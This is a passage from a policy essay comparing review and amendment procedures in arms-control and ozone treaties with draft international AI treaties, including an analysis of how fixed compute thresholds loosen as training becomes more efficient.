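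Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention has its own organisation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW has several hundred staff, including inspectors, as well as a 41-member executive council and a conference of the parties that meets every year. The reviews of November 2018 and May 2023 both ended without an agreed report, mainly because governments disagreed over chemical attacks in Syria and how the OPCW had investigated them. But the conference of the parties made three major decisions between 2018 and 2021.

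| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | The OPCW may identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria | 82 votes to 24 |
| November 2019 | New groups of nerve agents join the most strictly controlled list | Consensus |
| April 2021 | Syria loses its vote and its right to hold office in the OPCW | 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions |

Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference settles procedural questions by a simple majority of the members present and voting. On matters of substance, members should reach consensus if they can. If they can't, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and keeps looking for agreement, after which two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the decision. Abstentions don't count, so supporters needed 71 votes in 2018 and 68 in 2021. They had a comfortable margin both times. The NPT's rules also allow a two-thirds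 vote on substance, but NPT members, unlike the chemical convention's, don't use it.

The 2018 decision came from a special session that Britain requested after a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. The year before, Russia had used its veto in the UN Security Council to end the joint UN and OPCW investigation that assigned blame for attacks in Syria. OPCW inspectors could still establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. At the special session, members voted to give the OPCW the power to assign blame, which a single government had blocked in the Security Council.

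The decision led to a new OPCW team, which reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved and the places where it had made them. Syria did not, and the members suspended its rights the following spring.

In 2019 the members changed the convention's lists of controlled chemicals for the first time. They added families of nerve agents, including the Novichok type, which Britain had identified in Salisbury. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands had proposed some of the additions and Russia had proposed others, which probably helped the members reach consensus. The convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes, so the additions bound every party from June 2020 without new ratification.

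The reviews are special sessions of the same conference, so members could legally have voted on a report in 2018 or 2023. They preferred no report to a divided one. This makes some sense, because a review report mostly sets out the parties' views and plans, and a divided vote would weaken it, as it would an NPT final document. A decision to investigate attacks, by contrast, can take effect even if Russia opposes it, because the OPCW's staff can carry it out.

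The strength of the yearly conference may even have made it harder to reach agreement at the reviews. The dispute over the June 2018 vote continued at the review that November, where the losing side did not want to endorse the decision in a consensus text. The winning side already had what it wanted, so it had less reason to make concessions to get a report. The lack of agreement in both years has left the parties with no agreed assessment of the convention or common list of priorities since 2013. But inspections continued, and members who wanted a decision knew they could seek one at the next yearly conference.

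### Conventional weapons: what consensus left open

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a general agreement with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its review conferences can make new law by adopting protocols. The first, held in several sessions in 1995 and 1996, produced a ban on blinding laser weapons and stricter rules on landmines.

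The CCW works by consensus, and governments that wanted stronger rules have twice negotiated separate treaties outside it. As Ebo and Prizeman recount, Canada invited states to a conference on a complete landmine ban after states failed to agree on comprehensive measures at the first CCW review. Norway later hosted the negotiations, which allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote and produced the Mine Ban Convention of 1997. A similar group of states negotiated a ban on cluster munitions when progress on a CCW protocol was too slow. Supporters got stronger treaties than they could have got through the CCW, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

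The seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide what to do about lethal autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, so the operator may not know exactly what they will hit. Governments had discussed them under the convention for more than a decade.

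An expert group preparing for the review conference adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September, with elements for a possible international instrument, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report did not settle whether the instrument should be legally binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked the review conference to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol.

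The talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. The parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but again did not decide whether it would be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group may recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility was "still open". She called the result a significant achievement, though the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026.

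More than 100 states supported a new treaty. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that Russia dragged out the talks and resisted tougher limits, and that the United States also did not support binding rules. The supporters might well have got their mandate under a two-thirds vote, but the parties decide by consensus, so they could agree only by postponing the question that divided them, and any party can block a binding protocol again in 2028.

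The result is better than no mandate because the experts can now develop an instrument, not just discuss its possible elements. Governments often find it easier to agree on a text's content before deciding its legal form, but the two are hard to separate completely. A government may accept a strict rule because it expects the rule never to become binding, then try to weaken it if that expectation changes.

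Supporters can also turn to the UN General Assembly, which can start negotiations by a vote. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which regretted the outcome, pointed to an October 2026 resolution of the Assembly's disarmament committee in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. As with landmines, however, the states most able to build autonomous weapons could stay away.

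Procedural disagreements kept the conference in Geneva from its more ordinary task of reviewing how states were implementing the convention. Nakamitsu said she was disappointed by this at a time when conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing. The existing protocols still bind the states that have joined them, but the convention has no inspection body to check that they comply.

### The nuclear prohibition treaty's first review

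The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons held its first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The parties agreed on a declaration in which they expressed alarm at the modernisation of nuclear arsenals and said it was "imperative" to end reliance on nuclear weapons immediately. They also called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, because of the risks of using AI in command and early-warning systems.

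The most practical result is an agreed programme to help people harmed by nuclear explosions. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, and the treaty commits its parties to help victims and clean up contaminated land. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report, says the UN will manage the programme, which will match affected communities with offers of money from governments and private groups. PeaceLink's *Proibizione armi nucleari* (2026), from an Italian partner of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), describes the programme as voluntary.

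The parties put off a decision on an international trust fund for the same purpose. According to Ebo and Prizeman, they had already disagreed about the fund at earlier meetings.

The treaty has 75 parties. Another 26 states that have signed it also attended, as did 46 observers. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. The parties could therefore condemn nuclear deterrence without negotiating with any state that practises it, which makes their success hard to compare with the NPT's failures.

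ICAN's Melissa Parke argued that the conference had influenced nuclear-armed states anyway. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France had just expanded its law on compensation for test victims. The timing gives her claim some support, but veterans and Pacific islanders had campaigned on these issues for decades, and neither step affects either country's arsenal.

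### Ozone: reviews that lead to binding limits

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to assess the limits it sets at least every four years, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, the parties must convene panels of experts, which have a year to report. The parties then use the findings at their yearly meetings rather than at a separate review conference.

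Article 2(9) allows them to act on an assessment by making an adjustment, a change to the treaty's technical limits that binds the parties without new ratification. The procedure has four steps:

1. The secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties make every effort to agree by consensus.
3. If they fail, they may vote as a last resort. An adjustment needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting. It also needs a majority of the developing countries that have special terms under Article 5, and a majority of the other parties.
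4. The depositary notifies the parties, and the adjustment binds all of them six months later, including any that voted against it.

The double majority protects both groups. Suppose that 90 developing countries and 30 others vote. A proposal would need 80 votes in total, including at least 46 from the developing countries and 16 from the others. The developing countries could reach 80 on their own, but they could not pass the proposal without the other 16 votes. The original 1987 treaty instead required the two-thirds to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which favoured rich countries. An amendment agreed in 1990 replaced this rule with the double majority.

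The reviews quickly led to stricter limits. In 1987 governments had promised only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. After the first assessment, in 1989, the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000. After the next assessment, they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. In 2007 they used an adjustment to speed up the phase-out of the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs.

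An adjustment can change the timetable only for a chemical already listed in the treaty. To add a new one, the parties need an amendment, which must be ratified. They had to adopt one in 2016 to control hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate.

The Montreal Protocol's reviews led to stricter limits because the parties that received the experts' findings could change the rules soon afterwards. If they could not agree one year, the existing limits stayed in force, the experts went on working and the parties could try again at the next meeting, so less depended on any single conference than on an NPT review. A weapons treaty can have regular reviews and expert advice without getting similar results.

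In practice, the parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted their adjustments by consensus, as NPT parties aim to do with their final documents. The possibility of a vote may have made governments less willing to hold out, but the NPT also has a voting rule, which has had no such effect. The more important reason for the consensus is probably that the ozone problem was easier to solve.

Chemical companies had developed substitutes for many uses of CFCs, so a government that accepted an earlier phase-out date faced a moderate cost and could expect its industry to adapt. A few companies in a few countries made most of the world's supply, which made production fairly easy to count. The largest, DuPont, came to support controls and could sell the replacements. Nuclear weapons have no substitute that their owners would accept, and governments hide much of what they do with them.

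Article 4 of the treaty also bans trade in controlled substances with countries that have not joined, so a non-member would lose suppliers and customers. The treaty gave developing countries more time to meet the limits and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. An outvoted government therefore had good reasons to comply. A nuclear-weapon state that defied a vote on its arsenal would face no comparable trade penalty.

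## What draft AI treaties say about review

No treaty in force limits the development of the most powerful AI systems. Governments discussed AI a good deal in late 2026, but nothing public suggests they were negotiating a limit that a later review could tighten or relax. The existing proposals for reviewing such a limit come from researchers, who took much of their wording from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

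### What governments were discussing in late 2026

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the United States and China would hold talks on AI by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue", but both announcements describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and both mention a channel for reporting AI incidents.

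Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the United States and China to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Interfax-Ukraine reports, Trump opposed any global regulation that would control or restrain the technology, which would include a treaty capping AI development.

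A UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI in late November by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports 42. The draft covers only non-military uses and calls for developing countries to have wider access to AI. The full Assembly was due to vote on it in December.

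The UN also has a scientific panel of 40 experts, who began a three-year term in February 2026, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). The panel looks a little like the Montreal Protocol's expert panels, but there are no treaty limits that its findings could change.

Some legislators want to go further and ban superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far exceeds human abilities. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes American and British bills to do this. The American bill, summarised by Sanders and Casar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would make it US policy to seek international agreements to prevent such systems anywhere.

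AI companies have made proposals too. On 30 November OpenAI suggested industry-wide limits that could change as safeguards improve, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The same day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation with mandatory safety thresholds. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) notes that he still rejects a full pause. Neither proposal is a treaty, but OpenAI's raises the same problem as the draft treaties, which is that someone has to decide when safeguards have improved enough to change the limits.

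### Limits counted in computation

Most of the drafts limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip performs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before the model is trained. Computation is easier to measure in advance, and training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can look for.

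*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent proposals and found that their lowest compute thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. MIRI's researchers describe the figures in one of their own drafts as guesses (*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, If Anyone Builds It). The first threshold in an AI treaty would therefore probably need correcting even if the technology did not change.

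A threshold on training computation will have to change, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scholefield and colleagues note that proposals generally expect periodic revision for this reason. They cite the researchers Heim and Koessler, who think thresholds may need revising as often as "every couple of months".

### Miotti's yearly conference

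*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that governments ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. They would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation these needed.

Article X of the draft requires a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the treaty's operation, in words taken almost directly from the NPT, and to "discuss possible changes" to both thresholds. Article III also provides for a meeting at least once a year to review the higher threshold. The parties could presumably combine the two meetings.

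The draft is less clear about who can change the thresholds. Article VI makes a future international agency responsible for "adjusting" both of them, and allows the ban to be lifted if the agency finds compelling evidence that it can build such systems safely. But the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create this agency, the same kind of promise the NPT's parties made about disarmament.

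If those negotiations stalled, the conference would discuss the thresholds every year without clear authority to change them. Its members might claim that authority, because Article III recognises that the thresholds "will be updated over time". But a government that wanted to keep the existing thresholds could object that the treaty gives the task of updating them to the agency. The articles on thresholds and conferences contain no voting rule, so the parties would have to agree on one, and might well decide to require consensus.

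The draft also shows how a technical definition can go out of date. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. On a literal reading, those operations might not count towards the limit. MIRI's later drafts count operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format the developer uses, whichever gives the higher total.

### MIRI's treaty for all countries

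The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Its draft treaty for all countries appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty's review clause, in Article XIV, follows the NPT's almost word for word, including the requirement to hold the first conference in Geneva.

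Under the draft, the first conference comes three years after entry into force instead of five, and the parties "will convene" others every three years without a majority having to request them. The draft lacks the biological and chemical conventions' instruction to examine new science and technology, and it sets no voting rule for the review itself.

Amendments would be harder to adopt than under the NPT. Any party may propose one, but a third of the parties must support considering it, and it takes effect only if every party accepts it. The process is quicker if the treaty's Executive Council recommends a change, which then counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

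One government can block a change by either route. A government that does nothing also holds up an amendment on the ordinary route, but on the 90-day route its silence counts as consent. The 90-day route would help with changes that nobody opposes but many parliaments would be slow to ratify. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar 90-day procedure for technical changes to its annexes. MIRI's wording seems to extend the procedure to the main text of its draft treaty, which governments might find harder to accept.

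Changes to compute thresholds don't have to go through either route. The Executive Council can change technical definitions and methods by majority vote if the treaty's staff propose it. *Article III*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the council 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by region. They must seek consensus for 24 hours, after which a majority of those present and voting decides.

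If all 15 members vote, eight can change a threshold. Ten members make a quorum, so six could change one if only ten attended and all voted. The five permanent members have no veto, so the ten elected members could outvote them.

The Director-General, who heads the staff, may also change a threshold immediately, without the council's approval, if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If the council could not agree, the threshold would return to its old number, which would normally be looser, since the emergency power exists to deal with new dangers. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same change again.

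Another overlap concerns the annexes, which a yearly conference of all parties adopts and revises on the council's recommendation. MIRI's annotations suggest that the final threshold numbers might not belong in the treaty's main text. If negotiators moved them to an annex, it would be unclear whether the council could still change them alone or would also need the conference.

### The agreement built around two countries

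Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, published a longer draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China join first and initially make up the whole Executive Council, and other countries join later. The agreement prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and further training of older models above 10^23. Training runs above 10^22 need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

The council decides by consensus. A technical body can update the thresholds, but either country can veto its decisions. The Director-General has the same 30-day emergency power, but here a single veto ends the change. According to MIRI's *Summary*, amendments also need only the council's consensus, and the parties hold a review conference every three years.

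Their reasoning is that an agreement is easiest to adapt when few parties have to approve the changes. In MIRI's other draft, any of perhaps 190 governments could stop an amendment, while in this one only two could. But the other parties would have little control over an agreement that binds them. They could raise objections at the conference held every three years, or leave after giving 12 months' notice. During the notice period, they would have to cooperate with measures to make sure they could not pursue superintelligence.

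Scher and colleagues say that their council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". The comparison is loose, because the board belongs to the IAEA, is much larger and can take votes. Their council has two members and needs consensus, which makes it closer to the treaties between Washington and Moscow, where any change required both governments to agree.

The table compares the three drafts.

| Draft | Review interval | Main decision-making body | Voting rule | Who may change a threshold |
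|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | At least once a year | Conference of all parties, with an agency to be negotiated | None in the articles on thresholds and conferences | The future agency; the conference reviews and discusses |
| If Anyone Builds It | Three years, with an ordinary conference every year | Executive Council of 15, under the yearly conference | Council seeks consensus for 24 hours, then decides by majority; none for the review | Staff with a council majority, or the Director-General alone for 30 days |
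| Scher and colleagues | Three years | Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Consensus | Technical body, subject to either country's veto, or the Director-General alone for 30 days |

In the two MIRI drafts, the council and its staff would normally update the thresholds, while the review conference would assess whether the treaty as a whole was working. The conference in Miotti's proposal would have more to do, at least until the agency existed.

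None of the three drafts makes it harder to raise a threshold than to lower it. On MIRI's larger council, eight votes could do either, although changing the purpose of an article would need an amendment. This matters because the drafters expect the restrictions to end one day. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending them, such as years of success in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions, but leave the details open to debate.

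### Two agreements of a different kind

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, which would allow training above its threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

Under Miotti's cap, an outdated threshold lets developers build systems that the treaty was meant to forbid, while under the conditional treaty it lets them skip an audit. The institutes can respond to evidence about a particular model without waiting for a conference, but only if the model is above the threshold.

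Scholefield and colleagues say their structure is flexible enough to adapt to continuing research. They also cite domestic precedents for delegating revisions. The European Union's AI Act, for example, gives the task to the EU's AI Office, and a US executive order under President Biden gave it to the Secretary of Commerce. An official can revise a number faster than a meeting of governments can, but a domestic official does not need other countries' consent.

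The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is meant instead to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no limit on training computation, so its parties have no threshold to update.

### How quickly a fixed threshold loosens

Suppose that better algorithms make training *g* times more efficient each year. A developer who stays under a fixed threshold can then train a more capable model every year. After *t* years, the threshold allows

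g^t

times as much effective computation as it did at the start, measured by what the original algorithms would have needed to get the same result. To keep the original limit on capability, the parties would have to divide the threshold by the same amount.

Scher and colleagues use a value of about 3 for *g*, taken from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. That study found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times. At those rates, a fixed threshold would allow 6 to 147 times the original effective computation after three years.

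The table uses the central value of 3 and, as a stress test, an assumed faster rate of 6. That rate is slightly above the top of the range, but progress might speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. The caps start at 10^24 FLOP.

| Years without a change | Allowed if g = 3 | Cap that would keep the original limit | Allowed if g = 6 | Cap that would keep the original limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
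| 1 | 3 times | 3.3 × 10^23 | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^22 | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 243 times | 4.1 × 10^21 | 7,776 times | 1.3 × 10^20 |

Miotti's draft is three years old. If governments had adopted its cap of 10^24 FLOP in late 2023 and not changed it since, developers could now train models that would have taken about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023. MIRI says GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A cap meant to keep AI well below GPT-4's scale would probably allow models of that class today.

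MIRI's draft treaty sets its cap on training compute a little below what the leading models of 2025 used, to leave some room for progress. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model the draft uses for comparison, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly three times the cap. If training became three times as efficient each year, that margin would last one year.

Monitoring would also weaken. Under the longer agreement, developers need no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the prohibited level. With *g* at 3, an unmonitored run could match the original prohibited level after about 4.2 years. With *g* at 6, it could do so after about 2.6 years, before the first review conference met.

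The same problem affects the limit on hardware. Parties may keep clusters of up to 16 H100s (powerful AI chips) outside monitored facilities. At a rate of 3 per year, the limit would have to fall to about 0.6 of a chip after three years to give the same assurance, and to about 0.07 after five. That is less than an ordinary household computer, since MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most such machines. Enforcing that limit would require inspecting homes as well as data centres, and inspectors could hardly visit every home.

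Miotti gave a similar warning in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He argued that within a few years, better algorithms and chips could make it impossible to monitor the resources needed for superintelligence.

The calculation assumes steady progress, but a single discovery can bring several years' progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. If such a discovery came just after a yearly conference, the next conference would be almost a year away, which is one argument for the 30-day emergency power.

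Scher and colleagues would also slow the drift by banning research that makes training general-purpose systems much more efficient. If the ban cut *g* from 3 to 1.3, a fixed threshold would allow 2.2 times the original effective computation after three years, instead of 27 times. The 1.3 is only an illustration, because nobody has tried such a ban on AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That small number would help inspectors, but researchers can develop ideas without a large facility that could reveal their work. Miotti's draft has no article restricting research, so the historical rate is a better guide to how his cap would drift.

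Review would be needed even if the rate of drift were low. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other approaches to AI might need far less computation than today's, and that their agreement would not be robust to those approaches. In the conference version of the paper (2026), they judge the proposal technically sufficient "if implemented today" but warn that advances in AI could make it less effective.

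A threshold on measured performance would avoid some of this. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts text. Efficiency gains would not let a developer pass such a limit unnoticed, because the score measures the model's performance, not the resources used to train it. But a developer learns the exact score only by training the model, and by then the system the treaty was meant to prevent may already exist.

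### AI progress during one NPT review cycle

Three years and eight months passed between the end of the NPT's 2022 review conference and the start of the next. If the effective computation from a given amount of compute tripled each year, a compute threshold set at the start of that period would have allowed about 56 times as much effective computation by the end.

The measured abilities of AI systems also rose greatly in that time. METR, an American research group, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released seven months after the 2022 conference ended. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is at least 270 times as long.

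METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the second figure is roughly at the limit of what the test can measure. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. Its tasks mostly involve software, and a model that succeeds half the time may be too unreliable for many jobs.

The increase shows how much the subject of a treaty could change between two conferences. Delegates agreeing on rules in August 2022 would have been thinking of systems that could do a few minutes of skilled work at most. By the time they met again, some systems could complete tasks that take a person two working days. The increase does not measure how far a fixed threshold would have drifted, because developers also used much more computation, which a cap would have prevented.

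## Which lessons carry over to an AI treaty

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear weapons, but they have written little about review conferences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) surveys 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover deterrence, inspections, safety regulation and early attempts at control, but the survey reports no lesson about how parties should review a treaty.

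In the notes to their draft, Scher and colleagues write that governments have adapted the NPT through its five-yearly conferences, and they suggest that even three years may be too long an interval for AI. Their account of the NPT is generous, because its review conferences have not agreed on a text since 2010. The NPT's record suggests that the interval matters less than what the parties can decide between conferences and what happens when they agree on nothing. These lessons are inferences from how arms-control treaties have worked, and nobody has tried them on AI.

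### Changing the limits between reviews

Even a successful NPT review cannot change a binding limit. If only a review conference could change an AI treaty's compute threshold, the threshold would probably stay the same for years, so the treaty should let someone change it between conferences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) also says that a threshold should keep covering high-risk development as algorithms improve.

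More frequent meetings will not help much if every update still needs consensus. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology, meet every year and decide by consensus. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that Russia has been accused of single-handedly blocking updates to the control lists. By contrast, parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote as a last resort, and they adjusted their limits at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, according to the updated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

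The main objection to delegating these decisions is that governments lose control. A parliament might ratify a limit of 10^24 FLOP and later find its companies held to a tenth of that by a decision its government opposed. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, most parties would have no vote on the change. Overzealous officials could also impose restrictions with little or no benefit, as Scher and colleagues themselves warn.

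Experts may also disagree about where to set the compute threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than earlier models needed. They leave open which tests to use, and want a substantial safety margin until testing improves. Suppose one expert estimates that training becomes twice as efficient each year, and another says five times. After two years, the first would lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^23 and the second to 4 × 10^22. Both rates fall within the range of current estimates, so a government could find a qualified expert to defend whichever limit suited its companies.

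Secrecy would make such disputes harder to settle. According to MIRI's summary of the draft, the technical body would keep its test results secret by default, except for summaries. Most parties would have to accept a new threshold without seeing the evidence for it.

These are good reasons to limit the delegated power, but they don't show that governments should keep all of it. The treaty could let its staff lower the threshold by at most a factor of ten between reviews, and require a vote of the parties for anything beyond that. Governments would then consent to a known range when they joined. Each council member could also send its own experts to examine the full test results. Governments would still lose some control. But if each one kept a veto over every update, the limit would loosen as training methods improved, even though no government had decided to loosen it.

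### When the parties agree on nothing

After each failed NPT conference, the treaty's obligations continued unchanged. This default suits the NPT because a promise not to build nuclear weapons does not weaken with time. But a compute threshold becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, so a deadlock that keeps the old number favours governments that want looser limits. Scher and colleagues call their agreement resilient to pressure to relax the thresholds, because the council would have to agree. However, either council member could veto every attempt to tighten them.

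Letting the limits lapse would be worse, since one government could free every developer from them by refusing to agree. The remaining option is to tighten the limits automatically, as the original ozone treaty did. Its text, reproduced in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), made the 50% cut in CFCs take effect unless the parties decided otherwise. To stop the cut, opponents needed two-thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for at least two-thirds of consumption. An AI treaty could lower its threshold by a fixed fraction each year unless the parties voted to stop.

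Negotiators would have to guess the right fraction, which is risky. Suppose they divided the threshold by three each year, but restrictions on research held the efficiency gain to 1.3 times a year. After five years the limit would be about 65 times stricter than they intended (3^5 divided by 1.3^5), and might block medical or scientific systems they meant to allow.

The parties could correct this by voting to slow the schedule, or by tying it to measured efficiency. Automatic tightening would also improve the incentives to share information, because companies would have a strong incentive to produce evidence when the limit is too strict. Under a fixed limit, which slowly loosens in effect as methods improve, a company that finds a more efficient method gains by keeping quiet.

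### Whether the treaty should expire

The need to decide on the NPT's extension in 1995 helped non-nuclear-weapon states win concessions, and they have had no similar opportunity since. An AI treaty that expired unless renewed would give countries without leading AI companies some of the same leverage. It would also let any government whose agreement was essential demand major concessions in return for renewal.

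Expiry would be more dangerous for an AI treaty than for the NPT. Scher and colleagues would let existing AI chips remain in use under monitoring. They acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might then be able to attempt superintelligence quickly, and that dismantling the chips and their supply chain could delay such an attempt by a decade or more. A government that expected the treaty to expire could lawfully prepare a large training run and start it the day after expiry. Scher and colleagues also doubt that a pause of, say, five years would be long enough to make superintelligence safe, so a short treaty term could force a fight over renewal before the problem was solved.

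The central ban should therefore probably be permanent, as it is in their draft. The parties could put a time limit on the leading states' privileges instead. For example, the exclusive council seats of the United States and China could end after six years unless a majority of the other parties renewed them. The treaty would need to name a replacement council in advance, so that there was still a body able to act during a dispute over seats.

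Washington and Beijing might refuse to join an AI treaty that puts a time limit on council seats. But in 1968 the superpowers accepted a greater risk when they agreed to a 25-year term for the whole NPT.

### Who has to agree

At the NPT's recent conferences, one or two governments could block a text that many others might have accepted. Majority voting would prevent this, but a majority cannot make a nuclear-weapon state disarm, and it could not easily make a leading AI state stop training. Requiring separate majorities of leading AI states and of the other parties, as the ozone treaty does for industrialised and developing countries, would at least ensure that most of the states that must act have agreed. Institutions also give leading states extra weight by reserving seats for them. Wasil and colleagues point out that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced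 nuclear technology.

If the leading group contains only the United States and China, a majority requires both, so each has a veto. In a group of five, three votes would be enough, but the United States or China could then be outvoted and might ignore the result or leave. Scher and colleagues' draft requires a country to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable before it withdraws. That would deter most countries, but it is hard to see who would enforce it against either of the two largest powers.

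No voting rule solves this problem completely, but the parties could use different rules for different decisions. A simple majority is enough to set an agenda or require a report, because an outvoted government loses little. Separate majorities would suit changes to the threshold. Ending the ban could require consensus, since a mistake there might be impossible to reverse.

### Calling a review early

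The NPT has no procedure for an early review. Its inspections improved most after policymakers learned that Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite being inspected, a failure that Baker says drove them to strengthen verification greatly. Waiting for a similar failure could be reckless with AI. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement to be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

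Either an actual incident or a worrying test result should be able to trigger a meeting. One possible trigger is a model reaching a specified test score with a tenth of the computation earlier models needed.

A meeting called early because of an incident could go badly, however. Wars already under way dominated the 2022 and 2026 NPT conferences, and such a meeting would start in a similar atmosphere. Governments might also argue about whether an event justified a meeting, and companies might hide the event. Hatz cites a proposal by Ortega that developers decide in advance which events they must report. Negotiators could likewise define the triggering events in the treaty and let its staff confirm that one had occurred.

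The parties could also confine an early meeting to the limit in question and leave the rest of the treaty to the regular review, so that a false alarm would take up only a few days. To prevent abuse, they could cap the number of requests, much as Scher and colleagues cap short-notice inspections at 20 a year in any one country.

### One discovery under three designs

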